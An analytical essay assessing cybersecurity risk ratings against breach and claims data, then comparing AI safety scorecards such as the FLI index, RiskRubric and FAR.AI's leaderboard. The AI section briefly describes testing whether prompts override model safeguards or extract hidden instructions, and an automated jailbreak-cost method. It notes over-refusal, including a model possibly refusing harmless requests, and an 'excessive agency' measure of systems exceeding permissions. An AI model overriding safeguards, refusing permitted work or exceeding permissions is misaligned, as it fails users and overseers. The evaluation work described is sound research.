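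*STRisk* (Hammouchi, Nejjari and colleagues, 2023) reports the highest AUC in this literature, 98%, which is also the least believable. Its model combined network measurements with what people wrote about each organisation on Twitter, while a model using network measurements alone reached 86%. The combined model also included sector and size, so the difference can't all be attributed to the Twitter data.

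The sample began with 795 organisations that had been hacked and 3,016 with no known hack. The researchers reasonably suspected that some of the 3,016 had hidden a breach, so they used a set of models to find the ones that most resembled victims, and relabelled 347 of them as victims. They then trained and tested the final models on the new labels. This makes the test partly circular, because a model scores better when it matches the output of earlier models built from the same data, whether or not those 347 organisations ever had a breach. The tweets also covered the whole study period, so they could include reactions to the breaches.

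A separate test covered breaches from March 2020 to March 2021, using only information from before each breach. The model flagged 43% of them with three months of data and 71% with six months. The test included only victims, so it can't be used to calculate a false positive rate, and a model that flagged everyone would have scored 100%. The unrounded percentages match 3/7 and 5/7, so the sample may have been very small.

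### False alarms when breaches are rare

A model that catches 90% of victims sounds like one whose warnings are usually right. That isn't the case when breaches are rare.

A realistic base rate is available from Hu, Levi and colleagues (2022), in *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk*, who studied 38,345 companies. Between 1.00% and 1.55% of them had a recorded breach in a given year. At a base rate of 1%, a group of 10,000 companies has 100 victims. The network model would flag 90 of them, along with 10% of the other 9,900 companies, which is 990 false alarms. Its positive predictive value is then

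> 90 ÷ (90 + 990) ≈ 8%

About 11 in 12 warnings would be wrong. The stricter cutoff does better, correctly flagging 88 victims with 396 false alarms, but 82% of its warnings would still be wrong. The table shows the same calculation for the other models.

| Model | Victims flagged, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | Flagged companies with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network data, usual cutoff | 90 | 990 | 8% |
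| Network data, stricter cutoff | 88 | 396 | 18% |
| Business details | 90 | 1,089 | 8% |
| Website technology, general breaches | 78 | 990 | 7% |
| Website technology, ransomware | 61 | 990 | 6% |

The stricter cutoff misses only two more victims and removes 594 false alarms. When incidents are this rare, the false positive rate largely determines whether a warning is worth acting on. Liu and colleagues, however, argue that catching victims matters more than avoiding false alarms, because the purpose of a forecast is to encourage prevention. This makes sense only if responding to a warning takes few resources.

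The base rate in the researchers' own data was less than 0.04%, with fewer than 1,000 victims among 2.9 million networks. Screening all of these networks at the usual cutoff would have raised about 290,000 false alarms, and only about 0.3% of the flagged networks would have been known victims. The researchers illustrate the model with the five largest breaches of 2014, four of which it would have flagged. Home Depot just reached the cutoff of 0.85, and Target just missed it with 0.84. But around one in ten of the randomly chosen non-victims also scored above the cutoff.

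For the same reason, the model's overall accuracy of 90% means very little. As Liu and colleagues point out, a model that never flagged anyone would be right more than 99% of the time.

These figures are somewhat too pessimistic, because some of the apparent false alarms will be companies that had a breach and didn't report it. If three in four breaches stay hidden, the true base rate is 4% instead of 1%. Assuming the same detection rates, 27% of the flagged companies would then have had a breach, so most warnings would still be wrong.

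The calculation also gives a reason to doubt the 90% figure. At a base rate of 1%, the network model would leave 10 victims among 8,920 unflagged companies, and flagged companies would be about 74 times as likely to have a breach as unflagged ones. In Marsh McLennan's claims, companies in the worst Bitsight band had only 4.8 times the risk of those in the best. A model built from public blacklists in 2013 seems unlikely to have been so much better than a commercial rating. More likely, victims were easier to tell apart from random networks than insured companies are from one another.

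### What ratings add to size and sector

Hu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a security rating adds predictive value. None of the comparisons with insurance claims measured this.

The sample included every health care, oil and gas, and retail company in Bitsight's database. The unbreached companies make a much fairer comparison group than random networks because they came from the same database and sectors as the breached ones. The ratings ran from May 2017 to May 2019 and the breach records ran to May 2020, which suggests the models were predicting breaches in the final year.

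The researchers built three models with gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. They trained each model on a random 70% of the companies and tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

| Information in the model | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sector and number of employees | 76.5% | 76.1–76.8% |
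| The same, plus Bitsight's scores | 77.8% | 77.3–78.2% |
| The same, plus data on suppliers | 78.8% | 78.4–79.3% |

Bitsight's scores add 1.3 percentage points to the AUC, and the supplier data adds another 1.0. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%, so nearly all of the full model's advantage over guessing comes from two facts that anyone can look up.

A rough calculation shows what this means for a buyer screening 10,000 companies, 155 of which have a breach. It assumes that the models' risk scores follow bell curves of the same width for breached and unbreached companies. If the buyer accepts false alarms for 10% of the unbreached companies, or 985 companies, the simple model catches about 62 of the 155. With the same number of false alarms, adding the ratings raises this to about 65, and adding the supplier data raises it to about 68.

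Even this may overstate the benefit for a buyer who can investigate only a few companies. Adding the ratings did not noticeably increase the number of breaches found among the companies the models ranked as riskiest, and the improvement came further down the list.

The test also favored Bitsight because the model could weight Bitsight's separate scores, for faults such as slow patching and missing email protection, in whatever way worked best. A buyer usually sees an overall rating that uses weights Bitsight has chosen. In Marsh McLennan's claims data, that overall rating did worse than four of its components.

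Ratings may add more than 1.3 points. Hu and colleagues relied on recorded breaches, and American health care organisations have to report theirs. Being a hospital or other health care provider was one of the strongest predictors of a breach in the full model, so sector may partly predict who has to report a breach rather than who suffers one. This would make the simple forecast look better than it is and leave less for the ratings to add. Using insurance claims as the outcome would avoid much of this problem.

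The ratings could also look better than they are because the employee numbers seem to be rough. The researchers list the ten companies whose risk rose most when they added ratings and supplier data to the simple model, and eight have exactly 100 employees. If the model has only an approximate size for each company, any other measurement related to size can improve the forecast by making that information more precise. Bitsight's ratings tend to fall as companies grow, and larger companies tend to have more suppliers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their supplier data may partly reflect how complex a company is. A better measure of size might shrink the gains from both the ratings and the supplier data.

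The intervals around the AUCs are probably also too narrow, because they measure only how much the results changed when the researchers divided the same companies differently. A new set of companies would add further variation. Bitsight supplied data and feedback for the study, but the improvement was small, which hardly suggests that Bitsight influenced the result in its own favour.

The random split is the most important limit on using ratings as a forecast. It shows that the model works on other companies from the same period, but not that it would work in later years, after attackers have changed their methods and Bitsight has changed its formula. Liu and colleagues split their data by date but compared victims with random networks, while Hu and colleagues had a realistic comparison group but did not split by date. A convincing test would need a split by date, a realistic comparison group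 and more than three sectors.

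## Disagreement between raters and counts that grow with size

The studies so far tested one rater at a time against breaches or claims. A buyer can also ask several raters to score the same company and see whether they agree. This check needs no breach records and can reveal a problem quickly, because two very different scores cannot both be good estimates of the company's risk.

### Four scores for one university

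In *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management* (2021), Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues asked ten rating firms to score the researchers' own university, the University at Albany in New York State. Four agreed, and the others wanted a fee first. To compare the results, the researchers divided each score by the highest score on that firm's scale.

| Rater | Score | Share of maximum | Rater's interpretation |
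|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 482 out of 850 | 57% | High risk |
| Bitsight | 540–570 out of 900 | 60–63% | Bottom 30% of education |
| RiskRecon | 6.8 out of 10 | 68% | Bottom 20% of education |
| ComplyScore | 80 out of 100 | 80% | Grade B |

They concluded that the scores were similar in some ways but did not entirely converge. The percentages are a poor measure of the disagreement because the scales don't all start at zero. Bitsight's starts at 250, so a score of 540 to 570 is only 45% to 49% of the way up the scale. Raters also differ in what counts as a normal score. RiskRecon's 6.8 looks better than Bitsight's score, but RiskRecon placed the university lower within its sector than Bitsight did.

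Three of the four raters judged the university to be doing badly, by their own interpretations of their scores. The exception was ComplyScore, which gave it 80. That was only an initial score, and ComplyScore's full assessment relies on questionnaires and documents from the organisation being scored, so the 80 is weak evidence about whether outside-in raters agree.

The detailed findings conflict more seriously. Bitsight reported that botnet infections and spam were highly likely and that intruders might already have exploited some devices. RiskRecon gave the university 10 out of 10 for the absence of current compromises, and ComplyScore found no infections in the past 12 months. Bitsight may have had sensors that the others lacked, or it may have attributed someone else's infected machines to the university, but the study doesn't show which.

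The raters also seemed to disagree about web encryption. Out-of-date certificates lowered Bitsight's rating, while RiskRecon gave the university 8.6 out of 10, above the sector average of 8.2. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Bitsight also rated the encryption settings fairly well for the sector.

One university can't show how often raters disagree. Keskin and colleagues call their study a pilot and ask for a larger sample.

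### Why disagreement limits prediction

Suppose two raters measure the same underlying risk equally well, and their mistakes are unrelated. If r is the correlation between their scores, then

> correlation of one rater's scores with breaches = correlation of the true risk with breaches × √r

If r is 0.5, each rater's scores keep about 71% of the correlation that an error-free rating would have. If r is 0.25, they keep half. Averaging the two raters' scores cancels some of their errors, so if r is 0.5, the average keeps about 82%. This is a good reason to consult more than one rater, as both Keskin and colleagues and SecurityScorecard's *6 Myths About Cybersecurity Ratings (and 1 Truth)* recommend.

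The formula depends heavily on its assumptions. If one rater is much better than the other, their disagreement places no such limit on the better one, though a buyer may not know which that is. The raters probably also make some of the same mistakes, because they use many of the same public registries to work out who owns which machines. Shared mistakes make raters agree more without making them more accurate. The common standards that Keskin and colleagues want might also bring scores closer together without improving any forecast.

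Larger studies have compared scores for individual software flaws. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four scoring systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months. The systems agreed very little, even on which flaws were the most urgent. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) applied three of those systems and one other to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015, and also found strong disagreement.

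Some of this disagreement is intentional. Among the systems Koscinski and colleagues tested, CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, while EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will use it within 30 days. A severe flaw can still be unlikely to attract an attack. But security raters also have to decide which unpatched flaws matter most, and these results suggest that reasonable methods can give very different answers.

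### What scans get wrong or cannot see

Critics of security ratings often blame the underlying data. In *Security Ratings Are a Dangerous Fantasy*, Junio (2020) argued that ratings don't predict breaches and that raters lack accurate maps of companies' networks. Junio was chief executive of Expanse, a competitor of the rating firms, and the article offers no breach data. The insurance claims contradict his first argument, since companies with low Bitsight ratings had more incidents, but his objections to the data have more support.

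The two complaints that the research firm Forrester hears most often are wrong attribution and a tedious dispute process that leaves all the power with the rater, according to its *Cybersecurity Risk Ratings Are Here To Stay*. SecurityScorecard's chief executive concedes that attribution can be difficult, but says the firm corrects mistakes for free, even for organisations that aren't customers.

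Free corrections help but are likely to be one-sided. A company has good reason to report a mistake that lowers its score but little reason to report one that raises it. Companies that never check their ratings won't report either kind. Corrections may make ratings fairer to the companies that request them while making comparisons with other companies less reliable.

Mapping internet addresses to organisations leaves errors even when done carefully. Edwards and colleagues report that Bitsight's researchers identified each organisation's addresses by hand, including those of its subsidiaries, and that a second researcher checked the result. By 2015 they had mapped 1.8 billion addresses, 42% of those available under the older internet addressing system. But many machines can share one address, and an address can pass from one machine to another. When a company moves its systems to the cloud,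 its own network appears to shrink and the cloud provider's appears to grow.

Shared hosting causes a similar problem, because one address may serve many unrelated websites. If criminals take over one site and the address is blacklisted, a rater may lower the other sites' scores too. Even identifying the responsible hosting company is difficult. Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues (2017) note in *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* that many hosting providers share a network with about seven others, so blaming the network's operator can mean blaming the wrong firm.

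Junio also complained that ratings are out of date by the time anyone reads them. The scans that Edwards and colleagues used took about a month. SecurityScorecard says it now scans 4.1 billion addresses every week and a half. A ten-day delay is frustrating for a company that has just fixed a fault, but it probably matters little for a one-year forecast. Edwards and colleagues found that their measurements changed little from month to month. Old ownership records are more worrying because cloud providers reassign addresses quickly.

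More frequent scans would not reveal internal controls. In the Marsh McLennan questionnaire study that ranked automated hardening first, the next three controls were tight limits on administrators' accounts, monitoring of individual devices, and keeping and checking activity logs. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, says that scans can rarely detect such controls. Organisations with the limits on administrators' accounts were 2.9 times less likely to make a claim, though other differences between the organisations may explain part of that.

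SecurityScorecard replies that visible faults often indicate internal ones, and that companies can add documents about their internal security to their scorecards. The first argument is plausible, since a company that neglects its public servers may well neglect the rest. The documents could fill some gaps, but they come from the company being scored, so a rating that uses them is no longer fully outside-in. The review also notes, in the raters' favour, that the systems a scan can reach are exactly the ones attackers see.

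Junio's complaint that raters publish no error estimates is harder to answer. Without a margin of error, a buyer can't tell whether a 20-point difference between two suppliers means anything. His objection to subjective weights is less convincing now that SecurityScorecard fits its weights to past breaches, although this creates the problem of testing a score on the data used to build it.

In its earlier post, Forrester expected ratings to become unavoidable for suppliers, although it knew of no customer that had turned down business purely because of a poor rating. Forrester's *Cyber Risk Ratings Fade Out; Actionable Intelligence Takes The Spotlight* (2026) instead expects ratings to lose influence as customers pay more attention to the findings behind them. Forrester relied on interviews with customers and vendors, so this is evidence about what buyers find useful, not about how well ratings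 predict breaches.

### How a count becomes a measure of size

A volume-based metric counts things, such as open ports or infected machines, without dividing by the size of what was examined. These counts are easy to collect but also easy to misread, and an AI scorecard that counts tests or documents has the same problem.

In 2013, the security company McAfee ranked the Netherlands third in the world for hosting servers that control botnets. A news organisation called the country a paradise for cybercriminals, and the issue reached parliament. The Dutch hosting industry replied that the country ranked high because it had so many servers, not because its companies were careless.

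Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues tested this argument on 45,358 hosting providers worldwide. They counted the phishing sites on each provider's network in 2015, most of which criminals had set up by taking over legitimate customers' accounts. They then predicted the counts from the number of addresses each provider had, the number of those addresses that hosted websites, the number of domains it hosted, and the share of those domains on shared addresses. These four numbers explained 84% of the variation in the counts, without any measure of security.

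Security could still account for more than 16% of the problem. If large providers tend to be more or less careful than small ones, the model will attribute some of that difference to size. The sample also ranged from tiny firms to very large ones, and size will explain most of the variation in almost any count across such a range.

To study factors other than size, the researchers selected 105 providers that closely resembled others in the sample and collected more information about them. Providers had more phishing if they hosted popular websites or made heavy use of common publishing software, and less if they charged higher prices. Together, these and other factors explained 77% of the variation that remained. Expensive providers might have less phishing because their security is better, or because they attract more careful customers.

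Adding direct measures of security may improve such a model very little. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a study of shared hosting in which the number of addresses and domains explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Hu and colleagues found a similarly small gain when they added Bitsight's scores to size and sector.

### Two firms, counted two ways

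An invented example shows why neither a raw count nor a rate is enough. A scan finds the following at two firms. The last row assumes that each faulty machine independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting in an intruder during the year.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Machines visible online | 10,000 | 100 |
| Faulty machines | 200 | 10 |
| Share of machines with a fault | 2% | 10% |
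| Chance of a break-in within a year | 18% | 1% |

The large firm has 20 times as many faults, but the small firm has five times as many per machine. The fault rate is a better guide to how carefully each firm maintains its machines, but a buyer who used it to avoid break-ins would choose the large firm, which is about 18 times as likely to have one. If attackers attacked the large firm's machines twice as hard because it had more to steal, its chance of a break-in would rise to about 33%, even with the same faults.

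The rate can mislead even as a measure of how careful a firm is. Suppose 8,000 of the large firm's machines are idle spares with no faults. Then 10% of the 2,000 it uses are faulty, the same rate as at the small firm. A firm with two visible machines can only have a rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. A signal from one address will be much less reliable than a signal from a million, though SecurityScorecard says that size "doesn't matter" and may be right that it can find signals in both cases.

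The result also depends on which measure of size the abuse count is divided by. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) uses three: the addresses a provider routes, the addresses it uses for hosting, and the domains it hosts. A provider that puts thousands of websites on a few addresses will look worse per address than per domain, so the method ranks providers separately on each measure. Ranking makes different kinds of abuse easier to compare, but it hides how far apart providers are. The worst provider could be slightly worse than the next or ten times worse.

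Edwards and colleagues, who linked outside measurements to botnet infections, corrected for organisation size in two ways. They divided the counts of infections and shared files by the number of employees. They measured encryption faults and risky services as a share of each organisation's visible services.

Both corrections had weaknesses. A university's employee count leaves out its students, and a telecoms company's leaves out the customers on its network, so some organisations had more infections than employees. The shares were often 0% or 100%, because an organisation had misconfigured either none of its encrypted services or all of them. The researchers informally tried dividing by the number of addresses instead and got similar results, which is reassuring, although address counts have the attribution problems already described.

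Edwards and colleagues found that organisations with any infection were more likely to have some file sharing, as expected, but had slightly fewer shared files per employee than organisations without infections. They suspected that zero infections was an unrealistic threshold, but dividing by the number of employees may also explain this odd result. A large organisation is more likely to have at least one infection, while a single shared file produces a much higher rate at a company with ten employees than at one with 10,000. Infected organisations could therefore have fewer shared files per employee even if file sharing makes infection more likely.

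A better approach is to estimate how many faults an organisation of a given size would normally have and compare the actual number with that. SecurityScorecard does roughly this by comparing an organisation with others of similar size. The method doesn't assume that an organisation with twice as many machines should have twice as many faults, though it still needs an accurate measure of size.

### Separating security from threat and exposure

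Even a good correction for size leaves out how hard attackers try. *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) reviews research on cyber losses and what prevents them. It uses a causal model in which harm depends on the threat an organisation faces, its exposure and its security. Researchers can't observe any of these directly, so they infer them from indicators such as open ports or the number of employees.

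Woods and Böhme show that simple comparisons can make good security look harmful. In some of these comparisons, organisations that spent more on security or installed updates had higher rates of compromise. An invented example with 2,000 companies shows how this can happen.

| | High security spending | Low security spending |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily attacked companies | 72 breaches in 900 (8%) | 12 breaches in 100 (12%) |
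| Rarely attacked companies | 1 breach in 100 (1%) | 18 breaches in 900 (2%) |
| All companies | 73 breaches in 1,000 (7.3%) | 30 breaches in 1,000 (3%) |

High spenders have fewer breaches within each group but more than twice as many overall, because most of them are companies that attackers target heavily. The same effect could hide the value of a security rating if heavily attacked companies take more care over their visible faults. It could also exaggerate the value of a rating that tends to be lower for large companies, such as Bitsight's.

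SecurityScorecard's chief executive acknowledges part of this problem, writing that many companies rated F have escaped a breach because they have "flown under the radar" or have nothing hackers want. A rating that measures only security will miss differences in how visible or attractive companies are to hackers, however accurate its scans are.

Woods and Böhme find that security indicators help explain which organisations are compromised once studies account for threat and exposure, especially when a study combines several indicators. This partly supports the idea behind security ratings, which also combine many measurements. It doesn't validate any particular rater's weights, and outside scans capture only some of the relevant indicators.

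Woods and Böhme concluded that the available evidence could not show which security measures reduce harm. The 2024 review reached a more definite answer by adding reports from insurers and security companies. It ranked reducing the number of ways into a network first and fast patching second. Outsiders can partly observe both. However, few of the studies were designed to separate cause from correlation, and researchers have mostly studied the controls that are easiest to measure.

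How a score should treat company size depends on the decision the buyer is making. Sarabi and colleagues acknowledge that a model like theirs may mainly separate large corporations from small ones, but argue that size and sector are real causes of risk and that a forecast shouldn't remove them. An insurer setting a price would want them included. A company choosing between two payroll suppliers of similar size needs a score that can distinguish between suppliers that are alike in size and sector. For this purpose, Sarabi and colleagues suggest comparing each company with its peers, and they report that their model's risk estimates still varied substantially among companies of the same type.

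## How AI safety scorecards and leaderboards are built

The main AI safety scores for companies rely mostly on documents and expert judgement, while those for models rely on answers to test prompts. In both cases, people choose the weight of each component, whereas the cybersecurity ratings firm SecurityScorecard fits its weights to data on past breaches.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades for companies

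The most detailed score for companies is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose fourth edition was published in July 2026. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June from technical documentation, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent every company a survey about matters that firms rarely make public, such as whistleblower protection. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

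Seven outside experts on AI research and governance volunteered as graders. Each reviewed only the domains that matched their expertise and gave every company one letter grade per domain. The Institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could treat an indicator as decisive and another could ignore it. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averaged them across reviewers to get a score for each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

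| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Average of the six letters | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 (D+) |
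| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 | 0.33 (F) |

Anthropic's six domain grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published overall score is 2.66. The most likely reason is that the Institute rounds each average down to the next letter when it prints a grade, but uses the unrounded numbers to calculate the overall score. For example, xAI's overall score of 0.65 appears as an F, although it is much closer to a D- (0.7) than to an F (0). If the Institute rounds the domain averages the same way, every company's overall score should be higher than the average of its letter grades, and all nine are.

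Rounding to the nearest letter would not produce these results. With every domain score as high as that rule allows, Z.ai's overall score would be at most 0.82, but the published score is 0.88.

The unrounded scores matter most when companies score close together. Going by the letters alone, Alibaba is ahead of Z.ai, but Z.ai's published score is higher by 0.01. If five reviewers graded a domain, one of them could close that gap by raising Alibaba from D to D+. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential and gives no margin of error, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. The gap of almost 0.7 between Google DeepMind and Meta is much less likely to depend on one reviewer.

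### What the grades reward

The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five in the ranking. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's score directly, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators and the answers can fill gaps in the public record. For instance, Z.ai has published no plan for monitoring the models it uses internally, but it described several safeguards in the survey.

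xAI had answered the previous survey but did not answer this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers had other reasons to mark it down, including reports that people used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. Still, part of a company's grade depends on its cooperation, so the index is not fully outside-in.

Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The Institute lists the statement among its projects. There is no obvious reason why signing would make a company's current products less likely to fail, though an organisation that campaigns on AI risk may reasonably want to reward companies that agree with it.

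Past incidents also lower the grades. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the Institute's announcement of the previous edition, that scores for current harms had dropped considerably, largely because of incidents involving ChatGPT. As with Bitsight's ratings, a fair test of prediction therefore has to use grades from before the incidents.

Changes between editions are hard to interpret too. Four of the eight companies in the previous edition now have a lower letter grade. But the Institute has added two indicators, for major incidents and military use, and a new reviewer has joined the panel, so some grades may have fallen because of these changes.

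### Practices, disclosures and measured behaviour

The 37 indicators measure very different things. The table sorts them using the Institute's definitions. A few could go in another column, such as the indicator for published safety research, which is evidence of both disclosure and practice.

| Domain | Practices | Disclosures and public positions | Measured model behaviour | Incident record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
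| Risk assessment | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Current harms | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety frameworks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

Practices include testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release and paying outsiders who find faults. Disclosures include publishing the instructions that steer a chatbot and signing a voluntary code. The four measures of behaviour are sets of tests that other organisations run on the companies' models.

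If a reviewer gave every indicator in a domain equal weight, the four sets of tests would make up about 7% of the overall score and the incident record about 2%. The rest would come from what companies do and disclose, and the companies themselves supply much of the evidence on what they do. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot check their claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures.

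Meta's grade includes no measured behaviour, because none of the four sets of tests had results for its main model, Muse Spark. For xAI, the Institute used three versions of Grok: 4.1 for risk assessment, 4.2 for watermarking and privacy, and 4.3 for the tests of behaviour. This may be unavoidable when companies release models so quickly, but it means xAI's grade doesn't describe any one product a buyer could choose.

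The Institute wants its grades to make safety practices visible and comparable, and to create "reputational pressure" for higher standards. It doesn't claim that they predict harm. It also describes good test results as a floor, and says that its evidence probably understates the extent of harm. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* concluded that the index is more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for ranking products, which seems right.

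The index's stated aim makes it harder to test as a forecast. If a bad grade embarrasses a company into fixing its problems, the company may avoid the incident that the grade would otherwise have predicted, which would make the index look less accurate.

SaferAI, a non-profit research group, rates companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will identify and control serious risks. It examines how each company identifies risks, sets thresholds for action, plans safeguards and assigns responsibility. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its safety frameworks domain, but its own reviewers do the grading.

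Companies can change even a framework that looks strong when following it becomes inconvenient. The Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers first published in October 2023, scores how much developers disclose about their models. Disclosure helps outsiders find problems, but a developer could score well by thoroughly documenting an unsafe model.

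### RiskRubric's grades for models

RiskRubric is the closest AI counterpart to a security rating. It gives many AI models a score from 0 to 100 and a letter grade from A to F, using tests and public information that don't depend on the developer's cooperation. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit security organisation, created it with the companies Harmonic, Haize Labs and Noma for people who buy, build or regulate AI, according to its *RiskRubric Overview* (2025).

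The original version of RiskRubric.ai covered more than 40 models (Sima, 2025, *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*). It tested each model with over 1,000 prompts to see how consistent the answers were and over 200 designed to make the model misbehave. It also checked what the developer had published about training data and licences.

*RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) describes tests that check, for example, whether a carefully worded prompt can override a model's safeguards or reveal its hidden instructions, whether the model leaks personal data, and whether its answers contradict trusted references. The system keeps transcripts, so a security team can see why a model got a low grade, which a number alone would not show.

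The score combines six "pillars". The Alliance revised their weights in June 2026, as Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, explains.

| Pillar | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 25% | 20% |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% |
| Transparency | 15% | 16% |
| Safety | 15% | 16% |
| Reputation | 5% | 0% |
| Excessive agency | 0% | 16% |

Excessive agency measures whether a system goes beyond the task and permissions it has been given. A hypothetical model scores 70 for security, 60 for transparency, 90 for reputation, 40 for excessive agency and 80 for everything else. Its overall score is 75 under the original weights and about 68 under the new ones, even though the model hasn't changed.

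Catteddu says the Alliance removed reputation from the score because it mixed up the developer's record with the model's behaviour. Without reputation, the score describes the model more directly but could be worse at predicting failures. Bitsight finds that one security incident is associated with later ones, and the same may be true of AI developers. We would need to compare scores with incidents to tell whether reputation's 5% weight was too high or too low.

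The revision also extends RiskRubric to AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and to the servers that connect models to outside tools. The original had one testing program, but the new design lets several organisations run their own, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. Each must keep its raw results, get similar scores when it repeats a test, and disclose when it scores its own products. The Alliance planned to launch the new platform in the third quarter of 2026.

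A new "confidence index" will depend on how many testers contributed to a score. This is an improvement on security raters, who offer buyers nothing comparable, but the index doesn't measure whether the testers agree. From Catteddu's description, a model scored 40, 60 and 80 by three testers would apparently get the same confidence index as one scored 60 by all three.

Of the AI scores considered here, RiskRubric comes closest to being presented as a predictor of harm. Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) describes the score as a measure of "residual risk", calculated from the impact of an attack, its likelihood and how often it succeeds in testing. Catteddu expects the revised scores to better represent real-world risk, but doesn't report comparing any scores with incidents.

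Reavis suggests using scores to choose safeguards. A company might monitor a model more closely if it has a low transparency grade, or filter what users can enter if the model is easy to manipulate through its prompts. These decisions require an accurate description of the model's weaknesses, but not a probability of failure.

### Leaderboards that test safeguards

AILuminate, the test with verbal ratings, comes from the engineering consortium MLCommons. It marks models' answers to hazardous prompts, so it measures behaviour.

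A newer leaderboard measures how hard it is to break a model's safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI tested four models against misuse involving weapons and cyberattacks. It broke known attack methods into components, wrote software that recombined them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated how much an attacker using the same software would have to spend to find a method that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one risk area.

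The estimated cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 were cheap to break, with Grok the weakest.

A cost is easier to interpret than a letter grade because it describes an obstacle an attacker would face. But FAR.AI has only a lower limit for the two strongest models, since it found no attack on them that met its standard. It also assumed an attacker with little skill, and says experts could find many more attacks that work. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and does not claim to predict how often misuse will happen. It does suggest that governments could make its minimum standard a condition for buying a model.

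### Counts, refusal rates and exposure

Some of the evidence behind AI scores comes from volume-based metrics. These may mostly measure size, just as counts of phishing sites mostly measured the size of hosting providers.

The Future of Life Institute counts the safety research each company has published. Since 2023, Anthropic has published 46 items, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba 4, while the Institute found none from the other four companies. It doesn't divide these totals by the number of researchers or models, and it counts a minor test the same as a major discovery.

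The list may be inconsistent because its two sets of compilers could easily have defined "safety research" differently. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the entries up to July 2025, and the Institute's staff added later work and five more companies.

Counts like these could mislead a forecast, because a large developer has more staff to write papers and more users whom its products can harm. The companies with the most papers might therefore have the most incidents, even if the research made every model safer. The reviewers evidently didn't grade on the count alone, since OpenAI received a D+ for existential safety with 28 items and Google DeepMind a D with 40.

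The number of evaluations a company runs is another such measure. In its summary, the Institute lists nine kinds of biological and chemical testing for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and it attributes OpenAI's lead in risk assessment partly to this breadth. Breadth is valuable because a company can't find a hazard it doesn't look for. But one of OpenAI's nine is a reward scheme for outsiders who find faults, so the totals depend on what counts as a test. The totals also leave out what the tests found and whether the company acted on the results.

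Refusal rates avoid part of this problem because they are shares. AIR-Bench, a set of tests hosted by Stanford, contains 5,694 harmful requests in 314 categories drawn from regulations and company policies, and it scores a model by the share it refuses. A model that refused every request, harmful or not, would get a perfect score. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 has the highest AIR-Bench score of the models in the Institute's index, 0.94. It also has by far the lowest score, 0.46, on XSTest, which checks whether a model can be harmless and still helpful. This may be because GLM 5.1 also refuses many harmless requests.

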